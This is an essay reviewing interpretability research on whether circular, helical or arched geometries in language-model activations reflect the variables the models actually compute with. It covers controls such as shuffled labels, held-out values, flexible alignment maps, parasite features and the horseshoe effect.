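Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes on questions about time. A typical prompt gave three people's birthdays and asked who was the oldest. The table shows the percentage stress for five of the shapes in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The last row shows the result for the best shape when the test was repeated with shuffled labels.

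| Shape | Calendar dates | Historical events, 1900–2000 | How often something happens | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 15.7 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 48.7 |
| Logarithmic line | 29.4 | 17.5 | **2.8** | 54.9 |
| Semicircle | 11.7 | **13.7** | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| Circle | **10.4** | 18.1 | 16.8 | **29.8** |
| Separate clusters | 63.0 | 55.8 | 32.6 | 41.0 |
| Best shape, shuffled labels | 37.0 | 48.6 | 59.3 | 37.3 |

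For frequencies, a logarithmic line is the clear best fit, with about a sixth of the error of any other shape in the table. A displacement test that assumed even spacing would have failed there, and taking the logarithm first would have fixed it. However, the frequencies in the prompts were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically, which Tiblias and colleagues note may have encouraged the result. For time of day, a circle fits best, but not much better than a circle fitted to shuffled times, so it is still a poor description.

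For calendar dates, the circle and the semicircle perform similarly. In repeated tests on different splits of the data, the top shape for most tasks clearly beat only the shapes ranked third or fourth and below. Tiblias and colleagues then resampled the data 500 times and found a statistically significant winner for every task but one. But resampling adds no new prompts, and with enough repetitions even a tiny difference becomes significant.

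A single displacement, from December 31 to January 1, would be more informative, because the circle places these dates next to each other and the semicircle places them as far apart as possible. Most other pairs of dates do little to distinguish the two shapes, because their distances are similar in both.

The only task on which no single shape scored best was identifying who was born in a cold or a warm month. Because the task had only two categories, six of the seven shapes scored the same. The seventh, the circle, placed both categories at the same point. Braun's data have the same limitation.

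Some shapes also fit shuffled labels better than others by chance. Distances between random points vary less, relative to their size, on a circle than on a line. A circle can therefore get a lower stress from meaningless data, and a fair comparison measures each shape against its own fit to shuffled labels. A fair comparison also leaves whole values out of the fit, not just some of the prompts. New prompts about Wednesday show only that Wednesday's centroid is stable if the fit already included every weekday. When the fit omits Wednesday, a circle predicts where its centroid should be, and a wrong shape will usually put it somewhere else. The result still depends on how flexible the shape is.

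The shape that fit best also depended on the question. When the prompt gave the same birthdays but asked who was born in summer, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters by season instead of a circle. A theory that predicts a circle of dates could therefore be right about how the model represents the birthdays but fail when tested at the end of the prompt, where the model has already converted them to seasons.

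### Intervening with the winning shape

A shape can fit the representations well even if the network doesn't use it. When Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the two dimensions that best fitted the shape in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model's accuracy fell. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that those two dimensions matter, but not that the arrangement within them does, because noise would scramble a line or a set of clusters just as well as a circle.

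Kumar and colleagues' interventions have the same limitation, because they didn't move activations along the winning shape either. Intervening only on the directions that the shape occupied (at most five) kept about 61% of the effect of intervening on all the directions the probe had found (typically nine).

A stricter test uses the fitted formula to predict the activation for a value left out of the fit, patches in that prediction, and compares the output with the result from a shuffled fit. The shuffled fit has the same number of parameters and differs only in how it assigns values to points on the shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the helix comes closest to this test, since they tried both shuffled and held-out numbers. If the real fit works and the shuffled one doesn't, the result supports both the claim that the network uses the quantity and the proposed geometry. If both work,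 the patch probably succeeds for a reason unrelated to the order of the values. If neither works, the network may not use the quantity, or the experimenter may have patched too late.

A researcher should also test a straight direction, because activations can form a curve that the network doesn't need for the task. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers formed a clear curve, but patching along a single direction in layer 13 was enough to change the answer. The next layer copies the first number to the second number's position and adds it there along a nearly perpendicular direction. Moving the activation within the resulting plane changed the answer predictably.

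A single-direction theory of how this model compares numbers would therefore be largely correct, even though the model does not represent them along a line. The strict displacement formula still fails because the spacing along each direction is uneven. For addition, the evidence from GPT-J counts against a single-direction theory, so researchers have to determine the geometry separately for each task.

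The same experiments show that a correct intervention can look like a failure if the experimenter checks for the wrong output. Hindupur and colleagues had the model compare 3 with 10 and patched in activations from a comparison of 60 with 10. The model answered 3. The patch had changed which position the model represented as holding the larger number, and the model then copied the number in that position. An experimenter who counted only the answer 60 as a success would have recorded no effect.

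Kumar and colleagues tested 1,330 cases against four conditions: the quantity had to be readable, a named shape had to fit clearly better than a smooth curve, the shape's advantage could not come from related quantities, and intervening on the shape had to change the output. Only 46 cases met all four. Intervening on shapes that seemed to come from a related quantity changed the output about as often as intervening on the others, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the researcher has named the right quantity.

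### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known case of a wrong variable that looked like a curved representation comes from a network trained on Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, with no description of the board. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% in every layer of the network, while nonlinear probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. When they used the nonlinear probes to edit the network's activations, its moves changed to fit the edited board.

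By most of the checks above, the board representation was nonlinear. Linear probes failed to decode the board, nonlinear probes succeeded, and an intervention worked. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, from black and white to "mine" and "yours" relative to the player about to move. The best linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly better than the nonlinear probe's 98.7% for black and white.

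The linear probes were at most 75% accurate at classifying squares as black, white or empty. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes had apparently learned almost nothing about colour.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and write +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

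colour = ownership × player to move

where +1 means black. A linear probe can only add the two together, and no weighted sum of them gives their product. A nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication, so it succeeds even though the network stores ownership along a straight line. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes therefore shows only that the researcher's labels are a nonlinear function of the activations.

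A displacement test would have shown the difference. The displacements here form two groups pointing in opposite directions, and they match well within each group when sorted by whose turn it is. On a circle, they would spread over many directions.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the new variable by steering. They added one vector to each layer to change the owner of a square, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more elaborate method and 2.72 with no intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found "mine" and "yours" the more natural labels, and its linear probes worked even on a single-layer network.

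### Correct answers or likely answers

The alternative variables are fairly easy to list for Othello, but with broad concepts such as correctness or safety, a plausible label can hide the variable that the model represents. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many directions researchers have labelled "correct" or "safe" instead track an answer's *basin mass*, the total probability of all the ways the model could express that answer. Good models usually prefer correct answers, so correctness and basin mass are hard to tell apart in ordinary data.

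Yu and colleagues separated the two by choosing which questions to train on. They trained one set of probes to pick correct answers on questions where the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and another on questions where it strongly preferred a wrong one. The labels were accurate in both cases. On new questions, the first set chose the right answer more often than a baseline that took the answer text with the highest average log-probability. The second set did worse than that baseline in all twelve combinations of model and data set.

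Questions that a model gets confidently wrong may be unusual in other ways, so a further experiment by Yu and colleagues is more convincing. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely one as the target. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still picked the correct answer on 78% of the questions in a science test, compared with 50% for the baseline. The baseline is weak because it scores an answer's wording as well as its content. Even so, the probes could not have learned a direction specific to correctness from wrong answers alone.

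Steering gave a similar result. In Gemma-3-4B, a fixed vector, the average of correct minus wrong, favoured whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong. This could explain some of the prompts on which Braun's vectors backfired, although Braun didn't measure basin mass.

If Yu and colleagues are right, a researcher who tests for a direction of correctness will find that displacements on questions the model gets right point roughly opposite to those on questions it gets wrong. Their average will partly match the tested direction, to a degree that depends mainly on how often the model is right. A curve might fit these displacements better than a line, but sorting them by the model's own preference would be the better test.

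## How much freedom a curved explanation may have

When displacements fail to match a theory, a researcher can nearly always find a curve that fits them. The seven days of the week can be arranged around a loop in 360 orders (ignoring direction and starting point), and a smooth closed spline can pass exactly through any seven centroids in every one of those orders. If researchers may choose the curve after seeing the data, no result can count against their theory.

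The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that we can hold on to any statement, whatever the evidence, if we change enough of our other beliefs. In a displacement test, the straight line is an auxiliary assumption, so if the test fails, we can always keep the hypothesis by saying that the representation must be curved.

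Repairing a theory can be good science. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos later suggested a standard that separates the two cases. A repaired theory should predict something new, and some of its predictions should turn out to be true.

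### Matching any network to any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove what happens when the geometry is unrestricted. They use *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. An *alignment map* translates the activations at each layer into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's intermediate variables. The map must be invertible so that the experimenter can translate back.

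To test a map, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and uses the map to translate both activations into coordinates. They copy the coordinates for one variable from the source into the base, translate the result back into an activation, and finish running the network. The trial succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of successful trials is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

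Most researchers use only rotations as alignment maps, which amounts to assuming that each variable has its own directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Without the restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
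- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons to give each variable its own, in the right order, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Each input has its own activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table, writing the value of any variable into one coordinate and the remaining information into spare ones. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no ordinary input produces. We can choose the map to send this combination to an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists, and the spare coordinates preserve what later layers need.

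Allowing any invertible map would make the displacement test useless. For any finite set of matched prompt pairs, we could assign different random numbers to the two prompts in each pair. As long as all the activations are distinct, some invertible map gives the prompt with number z in pair i the coordinates (z, i). In these coordinates, every displacement is exactly (z₂ − z₁) times one fixed vector, so the random numbers pass the test with a cosine of 1 and no residual.

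### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore trained maps to see whether the problem arises in practice.

In their first task, a small network receives four short vectors and is trained to output whether the first two match and the last two match, or neither pair does. It reached over 99% accuracy. One proposed algorithm computes the two comparisons separately and then combines them. With rotations, the intervention accuracy for this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network represents the two comparisons. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, and the apparent evidence disappeared. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

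The second task uses sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. The model has to complete each sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the maps must have supplied the answers themselves.

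How complex a map had to be depended on how long the model had trained. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. Eight-layer maps were almost perfect from the start of training, as were four-layer maps apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, while the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that a simple map succeeds only when the model already does most of the computation the task requires. However, they say that they cannot justify this formally, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

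All these scores come from test examples that were not used to train the maps, but this usual protection against overfitting did not reveal the problem. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that never appeared in the training sentences. Held-out data are much more informative when they differ in kind from the training data, for example by including new names or a day of the week that the fit left out.

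A third algorithm for the first task begins by copying the first vector, and no trained map scored much above 50% on it. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small. So even a flexible map can fail in practice, but its success is weak evidence about the network.

### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that allowing only linear maps isn't enough. A *parasite feature* combines two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation. The inputs differ along one, and pushing the activation along the other changes the output.

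A toy network with two numbers in its activation shows how this works. The first number is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The network writes a plural verb whenever the second number is above zero, regardless of the first.

A linear alignment map reads a variable with one vector, w, and writes it with another, r. Swapping the variable gives

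new activation = base + (w · (source − base)) r, where w · r = 1

Let w be (1, 0) and r be (1, 2). The base is "man", at (−1, −1), and the source is "woman", at (1, −1). The reading changes by 2, so the new activation is (1, 3) and the network produces a plural verb. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb's number.

A rotation requires w and r to be the same unit vector, which makes the trick harder. The vector halfway between the two axes moves the activation to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. But if the two genders were three times as far apart, the same vector would move "man" from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would again be plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that linear maps can always produce such features when the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They prove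 a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained maps to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Rotations had some effect, but maps that added a linear transformation of just two dimensions had a much stronger effect.

Unlike that theory of English grammar, the second example is a theory that researchers had proposed. A published benchmark suggests that models add two-digit numbers with a variable that records whether to carry a one. Rotations could not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible maps apparently could. Swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 with such a map should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind worked well at layer 20.

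Yet removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Within the plane, sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. In subject-verb agreement, where the subject's number is a genuine variable, the two directions lined up. The researchers could also connect the carry signal to changes of amounts other than ten, which would make no sense if the model used it for carrying. The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive alone, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also represent the carry in some other way.

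In the toy network, changing "man" to "woman" moves the activation by (2, 0), whereas the intervention moves it by (2, 4). When an intervention works but its direction differs greatly from the average displacement between matched prompts, the researcher should suspect a parasite feature.

### Circles from word counts

A curve can also be real and easy to reproduce but still provide little evidence about the theory. Karkada and colleagues traced the circle of months to how often words occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the circle without using a neural network. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. When they plotted the two leading principal components of the data for the twelve month names, the months formed a circle.

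They then trained a small network to compress these lists of words and rebuild them. The circle appeared there too, because related words help the network rebuild the list. For example, a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas". When the network had more dimensions, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared, so in this network the circle was a way to save space. Roman numerals still formed an ordered shape. Karkada and colleagues likewise found that a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

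Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry and use it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere. A shape that matches the world may therefore come from the statistics of text, and the model need not use it for any calculation.

Some circles exist because a task requires them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so the data had no correlations like those between words for the network to copy. They also trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another.

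| Network | Normal accuracy | Only the circle or map kept | Circle or map removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| Directions between cities | 98% | 93% | 22% |

In both networks, the shape took up less than a tenth of the dimensions. Language models are harder to interpret because a circle in their representations may come from word statistics and also be useful for a task.

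A language model can also represent values on a circle without using that circle to calculate. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle at the position of the input month, but Feucht and colleagues found that it answers calendar questions by ordinary addition.

The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds rather than rotates. For gaps of up to one full cycle, most errors occurred when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". A rotation would pass December as easily as any other month, but a model that adds first has to convert 14 into 2. When the model answered a month question wrongly, Feucht and colleagues patched its activation into a plain addition problem. In 63% of these interventions, the output showed the correct total, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the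 total into a month. They caution that other models may work differently.

### A simple ordering that looks like an arch

Ecologists and archaeologists have long known that values with a simple order often form an arch on a plot of principal components, which they call the *horseshoe effect*. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* distinguishes an arch from a true horseshoe, whose ends bend back towards each other. A horseshoe is easy to mistake for a circle with a gap.

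Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain the effect with a model of voting. Each legislator has a position on a line from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each bill has a cut-point on that line. Legislators to the left of the cut-point vote one way and those to the right vote the other. If the cut-points are spread evenly, two legislators 0.2 apart disagree on 20% of the bills.

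A voting record is a long list of numbers, like an activation, so we can apply the displacement test to it. Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 changes the votes on bills whose cut-points lie between those positions, and moving from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the votes on a different set of bills. The two displacements are therefore perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, although both are equal steps to the right. The test fails completely here, even though the records depend only on a position on a line.

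For evenly spaced legislators, the first two principal components are proportional to

cos(πx) and ½ cos(2πx)

where x is the position. The first accounts for 61% of the spread and the second for 15%. Since cos(2πx) = 2cos²(πx) − 1, the second component follows from the first, and plotting one against the other gives an arch. The second axis has both political extremes on one side and the centre on the other, so a researcher could easily take it for a separate measure of extremism. In this model, no such quantity exists.

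Diaconis and colleagues found the pattern when they compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 votes from 2005, using a measure that compresses large differences. Their plot showed two horseshoes, which separated the parties, and principal components of the raw votes gave a similar picture. The effect is less familiar in some other fields, such as genomics. *Consequences of PCA graphs, SNP codings, and PCA variants* reports an arch in genetic data on oats, running from spring to winter varieties, and cites a search of the genomics literature that found only two papers discussing the effect.

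Principal component analysis only rotates the data and drops some dimensions, so it cannot bend a straight line into the arch that is often called a distortion. The voting records curve through their high-dimensional space because each step changes a different set of votes. Similarly, an arch in a network's activations is evidence against a straight line, but not evidence for a second quantity or any particular computation. Karkada and colleagues derive open curves of this kind for historical years by assuming only that years close in time occur together more often.

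### Testing the restrictions

The table lists several restrictions on the choice of curve and shows whether each would expose the errors described above. Only some entries come from experiments, and the others are what I expect from how each error arises.

| Restriction | Flexible map on an untrained network | Parasite carry variable | Month circle not used to calculate | Arch read as two quantities |
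|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the shape in advance | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Allow few parameters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compare with shuffled values | Probably | No | No | No |
| Compare with an untrained network | Yes | Probably not | No | Sometimes |
| Require a new prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Naming the shape in advance matters because there are many to choose from. If the days were placed around a circle at random, they would fall in calendar order once in 360 times. But if a researcher tried seven shapes at each of 32 layers, and each attempt independently had a 1% chance of looking significant by luck, at least one would look significant 89% of the time. The benchmark had proposed the carry variable before anyone looked for it, but naming the theory beforehand did not help in that case.

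The more parameters a shape has, the better it can fit meaningless data. A straight line would explain a sixth of the spread of seven random centroids on average, and one circle would explain a third. Two circles, with the second going round twice as fast, would explain two-thirds, and three would explain everything. Adding circles of any size and orientation can therefore explain away any failed prediction about the days of the week. The extra circles that Karkada and colleagues propose are more constrained, because a single free number sets all their relative sizes. The generalized helix has only eight useful functions for 100 numbers, so it would explain about 8% of the spread of random centroids.

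Limiting the number of parameters does not rule out parasite features. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a single straight direction already has 4,096 adjustable numbers. The maps that found the false carry variable needed only a second vector of the same length to read along one direction and write along another.

Testing a method on shuffled values, as in the helix study, or on an untrained network can reveal that it succeeds on anything. The eight-layer map scored as well on an untrained Pythia model as on a trained one, so its score was not evidence of what training had produced. Neither control can detect when a real pattern has been misinterpreted. A circle of months could pass both even if the model doesn't calculate with it, because the months are in calendar order and an untrained network has had no chance to learn that order from text. A better comparison is with vectors built only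 from word counts. If these also form a circle, the circle alone is not evidence that the model calculates with it.

Only one restriction works in all four cases: a curved explanation must make a new prediction about something that the straight version did not imply and that was not used to fit the curve. A flexible map should work for new names, but it didn't. Removing a genuine carry variable should damage addition, but removing the proposed one hardly did. If Llama rotated its circle of months to find the answer, the circle for the answer should appear where the model combines the month and the gap, but it appears only several layers later. If the second axis of an arch were a separate quantity, changing it while holding the first fixed should have its own consistent effect on the output.

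The weekday circle passes part of this test. Unlike a straight line, a circle implies that Sunday and Monday are close together, and they are in the models' representations. The stronger claim that the circle represents continuous time fails, because Gupta and colleagues found that moving halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted.
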